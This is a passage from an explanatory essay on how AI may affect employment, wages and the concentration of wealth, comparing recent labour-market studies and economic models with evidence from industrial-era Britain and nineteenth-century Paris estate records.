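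In a later study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) still found no clear effect on unemployment. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, choosing summer because many new graduates are looking for work then. They compared recent graduates with older graduates, with young people without a degree, and with recent graduates in earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons.

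Fairlie and Wu also considered that discouraged graduates might have stopped looking for jobs. When they included everyone who said they wanted a job, the unemployment rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

These findings are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a restaurant isn't among the programmers in ADP's records, but the household survey counts that graduate as employed. The survey also includes far fewer young workers than ADP does, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment. Still, its results make it unlikely that graduate unemployment has risen suddenly by a large amount.

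SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a smaller poll of 1,250 American workers, which YouGov conducted for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in July and August 2026. About 3 percent, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. This figure may understate AI's effect on employment, because workers may not know why an employer cut their job, and people who never got an interview would not have a lost job to report.

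### The missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimated the number of those missing hires in a November 2026 report with RAISE US. The researchers projected white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). On that path the United States would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it had about 31.9 million. The researchers attribute the difference of 1.5 million to people employers never hired.

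That number depends heavily on the projection. If white-collar employment would have reached only 32.6 million without AI, the shortfall would be 700,000. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall.

White-collar employment has already fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A slowdown in the whole economy would not produce this pattern, although higher interest rates could hurt some kinds of office work more than other jobs. Either way, the fall contrasts with the nineteenth century, when clerical jobs grew as a share of a growing labour force.

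The evidence on entry-level jobs is less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. If they normally made up 30 percent of advertisements, that means a fall to between 27.6 and 29.1 percent. Across the wider economy, their share hardly changed. Even a small fall can matter if it lasts, because fewer junior employees now would mean fewer people with the experience for senior jobs in ten years.

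RAISE US is not a neutral observer. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI and has partners including Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. The group has a reason to emphasise the problem it was founded to solve, and its partners in the AI industry may prefer to emphasise retraining over limits on AI.

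### Smaller pay rises

Some workers may keep their jobs but lose pay. Lichtenberg describes a study by Apollo, an investment firm whose funds lend to Anthropic. Apollo's economists used records of how people use Claude to measure exposure to AI in 321 occupations, then compared official wage data from before and after 2023. Real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while employment did not change significantly.

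Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers are missing out on about $28 billion a year, or roughly $4,800 each. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual occupations could greatly affect the result.

Apollo's result looks like the opposite of that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found fewer young workers but little change in base pay. The two studies define exposure differently, and Apollo didn't separate workers by age. A drop in junior hiring can't explain Apollo's result, because losing the lowest-paid staff would raise average pay, as it did in the office that replaced its copyists.

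Research from IESE Business School, which Lichtenberg also reports, suggests both could be happening. It used data on 138 million workers and found that firms exposed to AI hired fewer junior staff relative to mid-level staff. Starting pay fell most for junior jobs, fell less for mid-level ones, and stayed the same or rose for senior ones.

So far AI seems to be widening the gap between senior and junior white-collar workers. Morgan Stanley puts median pay at $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed. But Apollo found that the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most wage growth, 10.7 percentage points, while the highest-paid quarter saw no significant effect. A senior lawyer may stay above the line that split the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie, while the assistant who used to prepare the documents falls further below it.

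### New kinds of work

Some of today's displaced workers may find jobs that don't exist yet, just as nobody in 1850 could have trained as a typist. In Dixon's survey, about 6 percent of workers said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI models, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, compared with 3 percent who reported losing a job. But the survey doesn't show whether the new jobs pay as well as the old ones or will last as long, and people who label data may be helping to train a model that will later do the labelling.

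Official statistics may be slow to count such jobs. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour data can miss work that comes from new technologies. Some of the missing white-collar workers may therefore be in jobs counted in another category, though this seems unlikely to account for most of the 1.5 million shortfall.

Much of the new work may be outside offices. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, while areas including office and administrative support shrink. Construction also helped keep up the number of artisans after factories took over much of their old work.

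The difficulty is getting from one job to the other. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupations. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. In the 1920s, a free high school could prepare teenagers for office jobs before they had rent to pay. A 45-year-old office administrator who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and an income in the meantime.

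## How automation divides income between workers and owners

A firm that no longer needs office administrators may produce more than ever. The extra income can go to the firm's owners, to its remaining staff, or to customers through lower prices. Britain is the usual historical case for studying this division, because output there seems to have grown much faster than wages for several decades after 1780. Historians disagree about how large the gap was and why it closed.

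### Spinners, weavers and new occupations

When spinning machines spread in the 1770s, many home cotton spinners lost their work. But the machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, so many former spinners could take up weaving. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes how power looms then ruined the weavers. One power loom could make more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers, and the factories offered few new jobs. Average pay for handloom workers in cotton fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820.

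Economists separate two effects of automation on the demand for workers. A machine that takes over tasks reduces demand for the people who did them. It also lowers costs, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) builds both effects into a model of AI.

A hypothetical insurance company has 100 employees who spend half their time reading claims and half negotiating with customers. If AI does all the reading, the company needs only 50 people to handle the same number of claims. If lower premiums then attract enough customers to increase claims by 60 percent, it needs 80 people, and it would need all 100 only if claims doubled.

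Cheaper goods also help people in other trades, since a bricklayer on the same pay can buy more shirts. The jobs created by lower prices may not last. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) cites the economist James Bessen's research on industries that first gained jobs from automation and later lost them. Cheaper clothes, for example, attracted many new buyers at first, but once people had enough, better machines mostly reduced the number of workers.

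The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book explaining how machinery could reduce it. Liu traces the change to Ricardo's distinction between a country's total income and the part that goes to profits and rents. For example, an employer might sell £1,000 of goods, pay £900 in wages and keep £100. A machine that costs £30 a year might let the employer produce £850 of goods while paying £700 in wages. Profit rises to £120, so the employer buys the machine, even though output and wages fall.

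New occupations have the opposite effect. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) cites estimates that England had 253,000 lower-middle-class families in 1798 and 649,000 in 1846. Their share of all families rose from 8.6 to 15.4 percent, while the share of workers' families stayed at about 61 percent. The petite bourgeoisie therefore grew quickly in the same decades that handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, though few weavers probably joined it.

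AI may also learn the new occupations, which a power loom could not do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an AI that improves as it collects data. When cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, people do more of them, and their work produces the data needed to automate those tasks too. In this model, wages may rise for a while but stagnate in the long run.

### How easily firms can replace people

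The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift toward an input when it becomes cheaper relative to another. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

The labour share depends on whether this number is above or below 1. For example, a firm might spend $50 on wages and $50 on machines before the price of machines halves.

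| Elasticity | Machines per worker | Labour's share of the firm's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 | Double | 50 percent |
| 2 | Four times as many | 33 percent |

If the price of machines halves and the elasticity is 2, the firm buys so many more machines that it spends a larger share of its budget on them. Cheaper capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1.

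Some technologies can reduce labour's share of income even when the elasticity is low. If a new method lets each worker do twice as much, the effect resembles doubling the number of workers. Capital becomes the scarce input, so its owners can collect a larger share. A machine that takes over whole tasks also usually lowers the labour share, because money once spent on wages for those tasks is now spent on the machine.

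*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that most studies put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole at 0.5 to 1.5, and estimates it at 0.92 for the United States. These averages are a poor guide to how easily AI can replace workers in a particular job. A computer is a poor substitute for a nurse but may be a nearly perfect one for some translators. In Yango's model, AI raises wages unless firms can substitute it for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates may be too low for a technology that can do most of an office job.

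### Engels' pause

In an 1845 book on the English working class, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that Engels had described his own time fairly well. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

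Allen explains both periods with one model. After 1800, new technology made labour more productive, but the country had too little capital to use it fully. Employers needed mills and machines, and their workers needed houses and streets. Labour was a poor substitute for any of these, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2 in 1810. Because capital was scarce, the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

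The profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. By Allen's estimates, capitalists saved about 20 percent of their income and landowners about 14 percent, while workers on average saved nothing. As more income went to capitalists, investment rose from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. Once capital was growing as fast as the new technology required, wages rose along with productivity. Allen points out that this happened at about the time of the *Manifesto*, in which Marx and Engels predicted that workers would become steadily poorer.

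Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it also reproduces when wages stopped growing and when they started again, which is a fairly demanding test. But the size of the pause in wage growth that the model has to explain depends on data that are in dispute.

### Rival wage figures

Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, built a series of real wages from the pay of building workers. In *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008* (2009), Clark concluded that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution, and that unskilled workers gained most from modern growth. In Clark's figures, real wages rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, almost four times Allen's 12 percent.

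Much of the disagreement is about the cost of living. A historian who thinks that rent and food prices rose quickly will find that the same wage bought less. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared Clark's price index with an older one by Charles Feinstein. He accepted some of Clark's changes but rejected many others, and the combined index was much closer to Feinstein's. He also found that a smaller pause remains even with Clark's wages.

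Crafts returned to the question with better estimates of output. Crafts first recalculated Allen's comparison for 1780 to 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 39 percent and real wages by 18 percent. With the newer data, output per worker rose by 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27.1 percent. Wages still grew more slowly than output per worker, but the gap was much smaller than Allen's figures suggest.

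Crafts also found that the labour share hardly changed over the long run. The labour share can hold steady while living standards stagnate, because it depends on the price of what workers make, whereas their living standards depend on the price of what they buy. Suppose a cotton worker earns ten shillings a week and the price of cloth falls from two shillings a yard to one, while bread stays the same price. The worker can buy no more bread than before, but the employer now has to sell ten yards of cloth instead of five to pay the wage. Britain was exporting cotton cloth that was rapidly becoming cheaper, so the price of what workers made fell relative to the price of what they bought.

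The table shows the labour share as a percentage of national income, as Crafts reports it.

| Estimate | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Clark | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |

Crafts's estimates seem the safest guide to the labour share, because they use the newer output data and the right prices. On these estimates, the rising bourgeoisie of manufacturers and bankers instead gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Between 1770 and 1860, profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 percent of national income, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. AI suppliers and developers could similarly take income from the owners of older businesses without reducing the labour share.

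### Why wages caught up

Some historians attribute the pause to bad luck and bad policy. The Napoleonic Wars and poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Cheap American grain arrived after 1870. Allen's model reproduces the main changes without any of these events, so he doubts that they were decisive.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, argue that rapid growth in the number of workers held wages down, and they reject the idea that most of the gains went to capital. Crafts puts population growth at about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13 percent over the next fifty years. In earlier times, the extra people would have reduced real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result.

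Allen's simulation partly supports this view. When he removes population growth from the model, the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to house and equip so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly. Population growth therefore held wages down only in combination with something else, such as a shortage of capital.

The most famous inventions also took a long time to produce much to share. Crafts estimates that steam power added only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, but 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870.

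These explanations have different implications for AI. If population growth was the main cause, AI could have a similar effect even in countries whose workforces are barely growing, because a system able to do office work adds to the supply of such work much as extra clerks would. If the cause was a shortage of capital, heavy investment in data centres still might not lead to a recovery in wages, because a new data centre may run software that replaces workers, whereas a new cotton mill needed hundreds of them. More capital raised the labour share at Allen's elasticity of 0.2, but it would lower that share further at an elasticity above 1.

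Even if the optimistic comparison holds, people already at work may benefit little. In Allen's figures, average real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, a period as long as most of a working life.

### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

Average wages can hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relation to AI. Replaceable workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do tasks that AI can also do. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to produce AI but could also work elsewhere. Other workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

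The model has one equation for producing AI and another for producing everything that people consume. With one possible set of numbers, they are:

AI output = A × (replaceable workers)^0.5 × (builders)^0.5

Final output = (replaceable workers + AI)^0.4 × (builders)^0.2 × (other workers)^0.4

A is the productivity of AI production, and each exponent is the share of spending that goes to that input. The plus sign in the second equation means that one unit of AI does the same job as one replaceable worker. Suppose there are eight replaceable workers, one builder and one other worker.

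While A is below 4, AI costs more than the people it could replace, so nobody uses it. Above 4, firms use both AI and replaceable workers, and competition keeps a replaceable worker's pay equal to the price of AI. As A rises, AI becomes cheaper, so that pay falls. Builders move into AI production, so other firms have to pay more to keep them. When A reaches 8, all eight replaceable workers have left their old jobs and are helping to produce AI, for example by training and checking it.

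The table shows pay per person, with output set at 100 when A is 4.

| | A = 4 | A = 6 | A = 8 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 104.8 | 114.9 | +15% |
| Each replaceable worker | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | −43% |
| The builder | 20.0 | 33.3 | 45.9 | +130% |
| The other worker | 40.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 | +15% |

Replaceable workers lose pay before most of the gains in output. When A is 6, their pay has already fallen by 26 percent, while output has risen by only 5 percent. Other workers always receive 40 percent of output, so their pay grows at the same rate. Builders gain most because firms want them both to make AI and to work alongside it.

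Once A passes 8, everyone's pay rises with output again, as it did in Britain after Engels' pause. But replaceable workers don't regain their original pay until A reaches 32. If AI can also replace them in producing AI, as Jackson and Kanik allow in an extension of the model, their pay never recovers, and with these numbers it is about an eighth of its original level when A is 32.

In this model, retraining some replaceable workers as builders can lower the pay of the rest. When A is 6, a builder earns nine times as much as a replaceable worker, however many there are of each, as long as firms still use both AI and replaceable workers. If there are ten builders and five of 80 replaceable workers join them, those five earn much more, but the extra builders make AI cheaper, which reduces the pay of the other 75. American high schools narrowed the pay gap between clerks and factory workers partly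 because a new typist did not make a factory worker easier to replace.

Jackson and Kanik acknowledge two simplifications in their model. Displaced workers move to new tasks immediately and at no cost, and AI creates no new kinds of product. Adding the cost of switching tasks would make the transition worse for replaceable workers, while new products could make it better.

In this competitive version, nobody owns capital and all income is pay. The labour share therefore stays at 100 percent, even as eight of the ten workers lose almost half their pay. The winners are highly skilled employees rather than a new haute bourgeoisie.

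But Jackson and Kanik note that scarce chips, energy or land could replace the builders in the argument. If the builder in the table were a stock of specialised chips owned by investors, the labour share would have fallen from 80 to 60 percent with the same numbers.

### One seller of AI

Owners do appear in Jackson and Kanik's model when a single company produces all the AI. To keep the comparison simple, they leave out workers who neither build AI nor compete with it. The table applies this version to one replaceable worker and one builder who are equally important in final production. In this example, only builders can make AI, and AI is four times as productive as it was when firms first had a reason to use it.

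| | Before AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Replaceable worker | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Builder | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Owner of the AI company | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so firms adopt it more slowly. Replaceable workers' pay follows the price of AI, so their pay falls less. The monopolist also employs fewer builders, so other firms do not have to raise builders' pay as much. A builder earns about twice as much as a replaceable worker under monopoly, compared with four times as much under competition, but the country produces less under monopoly.

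Jackson and Kanik's model is more favourable to displaced workers than Athey and Scott Morton's, in which a small increase in the price of AI brings back no jobs and the supplier's profits go abroad. The results differ because firms in Jackson and Kanik's model can use AI and people side by side, so a higher price for AI keeps some people in their old jobs.

Monopoly profits are small at first. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, they do not exceed the replaceable workers' losses until AI is almost six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, a tax on the profits could not fully compensate those workers.

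### When wealth earns more

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) show in *Uneven Growth* how owners can gain from automation even without a monopoly. Automation increases firms' demand for capital, which raises the return on capital. In many economic models, people respond by saving more until the return falls back to its old level, so owners gain only temporarily. Moll and colleagues assume that savings respond less fully, because families sometimes lose or spend their fortunes, so the return stays higher. Rich households reinvest the extra income and the wealth gap widens, while wages can stagnate because part of the gain from automation goes to owners.

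In the simplest version of the model, the return to wealth is:

r = ρ + p × σ × α

Here ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and p is the chance that a household loses its fortune in a given year. σ is how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time, and α is capital's share of income after allowing for wear and tear. If p is 4 percent and σ is 2, a rise in α from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the return by 0.4 percentage points. That is worth $40,000 a year to someone with $10 million and $40 to someone with $10,000.

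Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on American investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the interest rate on government bonds has fallen. In their simulation, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounted for about 75 percent of the increase in inequality among the highest incomes. Average income in the top 0.1 percent rose in the simulation from about 3.5 times to about 4.5 times average income in the top 1 percent.

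The 75 percent figure is probably too high. Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation that would explain the whole fall in the labour share, but other causes may have contributed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs. Housing can raise capital's share without any automation, for example when rents rise because a city builds too few homes.

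The winners in Moll and colleagues' model most resemble nineteenth-century rentiers, while those in Jackson and Kanik's are skilled employees. These groups can overlap, as Moll and colleagues observe that the highest-paid people typically also have substantial income from capital. An AI engineer with a large shareholding would gain as both an employee and an owner, so the effect of AI on inequality depends partly on who owns the capital.

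### What the labour share can show

The American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Autor and Kausik cite. Generative AI cannot have caused this fall, which predates ChatGPT. Economists have blamed earlier technology, foreign competition, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of dominant firms. Evidence from more recent years is still mixed on whether AI has displaced enough workers to affect the whole economy.

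Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $120,000 while the labour share falls from 60 to 55 percent, average pay rises from $60,000 to $66,000. Autor and Kausik argue that this has been the usual pattern. They studied twelve rich countries and concluded that further automation would raise average wages in all of them. They attribute about 16 percent of real US wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

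This result is fragile because the formula behind it includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the answer depends on the unit of measurement. With capital in dollars, each 1 percent fall in the US labour share raises wages by 2.4 percent. With capital in hundreds of dollars, the same formula would probably show wages falling. Autor and Kausik also warn that their conclusion assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because dominant firms can charge more or pay less, they would expect wages to fall too.

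Small owners make the labour share harder to interpret, because their income is partly pay and partly profit. For nineteenth-century Britain, Allen valued owners' work at what salaried employees earned and counted the rest of their income as profit. If a baker made £100 a year and a salaried employee would have earned £60 for the same work, £60 counted as labour income and £40 as profit. If the baker then closed the shop and took a job at £70, his labour income would rise by £10 even though his total income would fall by £30.

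## Ownership, inheritance and the concentration of wealth

A baker who gives up his shop for a job may earn a decent salary, but he can't sell the job when he retires or leave it to his children. Profit from a business can buy property that keeps producing income after the business has closed. A few profitable decades for one group of owners can therefore leave their grandchildren wealthier than other people's.

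### From yearly profit to family fortune

If a French mill owner makes 10,000 francs a year and spends half of it, and a grocer makes 3,000 francs and spends 2,500, the mill owner earns a little over three times as much but saves ten times as much. If both earn 4 percent a year on their savings for 30 years, the mill owner ends up with about 280,000 francs and the grocer with about 28,000.

Then both die, and the mill and the shop close. The mill owner's only child still receives about 11,200 francs a year from the inherited savings, more than the mill ever made in a year, while the grocer's child receives about 1,120 francs and has to work.

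The heir doesn't have to be very thrifty to preserve the fortune. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal show in *The End of the Rentiers* (2017) that a fortune keeps pace with wages if its owner reinvests a fraction g/r of the income from it, where g is the growth rate of the economy and r is the yearly return on capital. If g is 1 percent and r is 4 percent, the fraction is a quarter, so the mill owner's child can spend 8,400 francs a year without ever working. If the economy grows by 3 percent, the child has to reinvest three quarters and live on 2,800.

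Large families made this harder. The French civil code of 1804 required parents to leave their children almost equal shares, so three children would each have inherited about 93,000 francs. The children could make up some of the loss by marrying other heirs.

### Estate records from Paris

In 1791 France began to tax nearly every kind of property that people left at death, however small the estate. The rate stayed below 2 percent until the First World War, so heirs had little reason to hide anything. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal used the tax records to measure inequality from 1807 to 1994 in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* (2006). They collected data on everyone who died in Paris in ten selected years between 1807 and 1902, then continued the series with published tax tables.

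Government bonds were exempt from inheritance tax until 1850, so the early records may understate the fortunes of the bankers whom Marx accused of living off the state's debts.

The rest of France was harder to measure, because nobody had compiled national tables of large estates before 1902. That year, Paris had 6.5 percent of the country's adult deaths but 26.6 percent of the estates in the national top 1 percent. The researchers assumed that Paris's share of top estates had grown at the same rate as its share of deaths, which puts its share of top estates at 24.1 percent in 1887. About 584,000 adults died in France in 1887, so the top 1 percent consisted of 5,840 estates, of which about 1,410 were in Paris. The 1,410th largest estate in Paris therefore marks the bottom of the national top 1 percent.

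This method probably understates how much French inequality grew. Most of the growth in Paris's population came from poor outer districts, which added many deaths but few large estates. A separate survey of families whose surnames began with "TRA" shows a steeper rise in inequality.

### A gap that widened after 1867

The table shows percentages of all wealth at death. The columns for the next 9 percent and for everyone else come from subtraction.

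| Year | Paris, top 1% | Paris, next 9% | Paris, everyone else | France, top 1% | France, next 9% | France, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1807 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 4.0 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| 1857 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 3.1 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 17.1 |
| 1867 | 53.0 | 44.1 | 2.9 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| 1902 | 64.8 | 34.3 | 0.9 | 51.6 | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| 1913 | 72.1 | 27.5 | 0.4 | 54.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
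| 1947 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 30.1 |

For sixty years the richest 1 percent of Parisians held about half of the city's wealth, apart from a few temporary jumps. Their share then rose by 19 percentage points between 1867 and 1913, mostly at the expense of the 9 percent just below them.

Within the top 1 percent, most of the gain went to the richest one in a thousand, whose share doubled from 16.3 to 32.8 percent. Only about 36 of the Parisians who died in 1913 belonged to that group, so two or three unusually rich people could change the figure a lot. But Piketty and colleagues find that the rise in the top 1 percent's share doesn't depend on a few very large fortunes.

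This timing doesn't fit the standard account, in which the bourgeoisie had divided by about 1850. The gap in wealth was already very large in 1807, and in Paris it widened mainly in the two generations after 1867. The missing government bonds may hide some earlier growth, but they can't have produced the later rise.

The national figures differ slightly. Between 1867 and 1913 the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose by 6.9 percentage points, but only 1.6 of those points came from the next 9 percent. The other 5.3 came from the bottom 90 percent, which included most people with a small farm or shop. The estimates also show some growth before 1857, though that depends on the assumption about the share of large estates in Paris.

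The new fortunes came from industry and finance. The share of nobles among the richest Parisians rose until 1847 and then fell, but nobles still left more than a quarter of the very largest estates in 1902.

The figure for 1913 may be too high. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2011), in *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth*, put the top 1 percent's share in Paris at 63 percent in 1912, close to the earlier estimate for 1902. If that figure is used, the gap still widened after 1867, but by only about half as much.

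### Fortunes in old hands

In 1817, Parisians who died in their eighties left on average about 60 percent as much wealth as those who died in their fifties. In 1902, they left four times as much as those who died in their fifties. By the end of the century, people aged 60 or over made up about a tenth of the city's population and owned 40 to 45 percent of its wealth. Piketty and colleagues conclude that the largest fortunes on the eve of the First World War belonged to retired rentiers rather than active entrepreneurs.

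Age isn't enough to prove this, since a rich man of eighty might have made his fortune from a factory he built at thirty. The 2011 study could test it because of French marriage law. Most couples owned jointly whatever they acquired after the wedding, while each spouse kept what he or she had inherited. When a spouse died, officials had to separate joint property from inherited property, so the records show how much of the estate was inherited.

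Piketty and colleagues then asked what each inheritance would have been worth if the heir had left it to grow. In their example, a man inherits €400,000 at 30 and has €900,000 at 60. At 4 percent a year, the inheritance alone would have grown to about €1.3 million. He has therefore spent everything he earned from work and some of the return on his inheritance, even though his wealth more than doubled. Piketty and colleagues call such people rentiers, even if they had jobs.

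By this definition about 10 percent of Parisians were rentiers, and in 1912 they owned about 70 percent of the city's wealth. They made up more than 70 percent of the richest 1 percent. Most of the others in that group had made most of their money themselves, so people could still get to the top through business, but this was no longer the usual way.

These results involve some guesswork. The researchers rarely knew when a person had inherited, so they estimated the date from typical ages at death and parenthood. Many of the very richest couples had marriage contracts that make inherited property impossible to identify. But lowering the assumed return from 5 to 3 percent reduced the rentiers' share of wealth by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

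In 1912 the richest 1 percent left an average of 2.4 million francs. At a 4 percent return, an inheritance of that size produced about 96,000 francs a year, or nearly 100 times the average income from work. The best-paid 1 percent of workers earned less than ten times that average, so a brilliant lawyer with no inheritance could live very comfortably, but not as well as the heir to a large fortune.

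Most of the people who collected the bulk of the income from industrial wealth in 1912 had not built the industries. If AI follows the same course, the founders of AI companies may matter less in the long run than the people who inherit their shares.

### What the First World War changed

The 2006 study dated the end of this period to 1914. It found that the First World War and the shocks that followed caused inequality to fall abruptly. The top 1 percent's share of wealth in Paris fell from 72.1 percent in 1913 to 63.1 percent in 1929 and 38.1 percent in 1947.

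Two of the three researchers have since revised that account. In *A Capital's Capital* (2026), Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal use the estates of almost 800,000 Parisians who died between 1807 and 1977, and find that inequality started high and declined only slowly. In Caltech's *Two Hundred Years of Wealth and Inequality in Paris*, Rosenthal explains that the First World War made Parisians much poorer but didn't change how the remaining wealth was distributed. Inequality began to fall only with the Great Depression and the Second World War.

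A war can destroy much wealth without making its distribution more equal. Between 1912 and 1927, consumer prices in France rose almost sixfold while the prices of buildings and shares less than tripled, so a typical fortune lost about half its buying power. If every fortune loses half its buying power, the top 1 percent's share of wealth stays the same.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the starting figure. The share fell substantially if it went from 72.1 percent in 1913 to 63.1 percent in 1929, but hardly at all if it was already 63 percent in 1912, as the 2011 study found. The newer account looks more reliable for that reason, and because it draws on many more estates.

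The war damaged the rentiers, partly because they didn't adjust to it. The richest of those who died between the wars had been able to spend about 80 times the average income from work each year, but they left their heirs enough to spend only 20 to 30 times that average. New taxes then made it hard for the heirs to rebuild the fortunes. Piketty and colleagues point out that about as many Parisians lived partly off an inheritance after the wars as before, but the inheritances were much smaller.

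### Why the richest 1 percent were not a class

Most of the petite bourgeoisie probably ranked below the richest tenth of Parisians, among the next 40 percent, who together held only 3 to 4 percent of the city's wealth. Few corner grocers were as rich as the 9 percent just below the top 1 percent. The averages for 1912 imply that people in that 9 percent left about 144,000 francs each, which would have produced nearly 5,800 francs a year without any work. That was almost six times what an average person earned.

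Kocka estimates that the upper bourgeoisie made up about 5 percent of the population in Germany. This also suggests that the gap that opened in Paris after 1867 was probably in large part within the upper bourgeoisie, between families with enormous fortunes and other rich families.

A percentile also can't measure a class's growth, because the top 1 percent is still 1 percent if the number of bankers and industrialists in a city triples. And it includes people who were neither bankers nor industrialists. In 1902 women left 45 percent of the estates in the top half percent, and nobles left about 13 percent of those in the top 1 percent.

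Wealth figures can't separate the classes at the bottom of the distribution. About two thirds of Parisians died with nothing to leave. A clerk and a labourer who left nothing both count as zero, even if the difference in status mattered to the clerk.

### Who owns the AI companies

A cotton mill usually belonged to a family or a few partners. The leading AI companies have a more unusual mix of owners, including founders, employees, pension savers, other technology companies and a charity.

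Millions of people own a little of Nvidia through index funds and pensions. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, owned about 3.5 percent, then worth about $175 billion. TSMC's largest shareholder, with about 6 percent, is a Taiwanese government fund.

Shareholders can control a company without owning most of it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, own only about an eighth of its parent company, Alphabet, but their special shares give them about half the votes. A pension fund that buys Alphabet shares gets a stake in the profits but not much say in how the company uses AI.

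When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation kept about 26 percent, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Investors valued the company at $500 billion at the time, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. A foundation has no heirs, so charitable ownership interrupts the process of inheritance that produced the Paris rentiers.

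Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That would change where most of the money goes, but it would have less effect on whether their families stay rich. A founder with $5 billion who kept the promise would still have $1 billion, which would produce $40 million a year at a 4 percent return.

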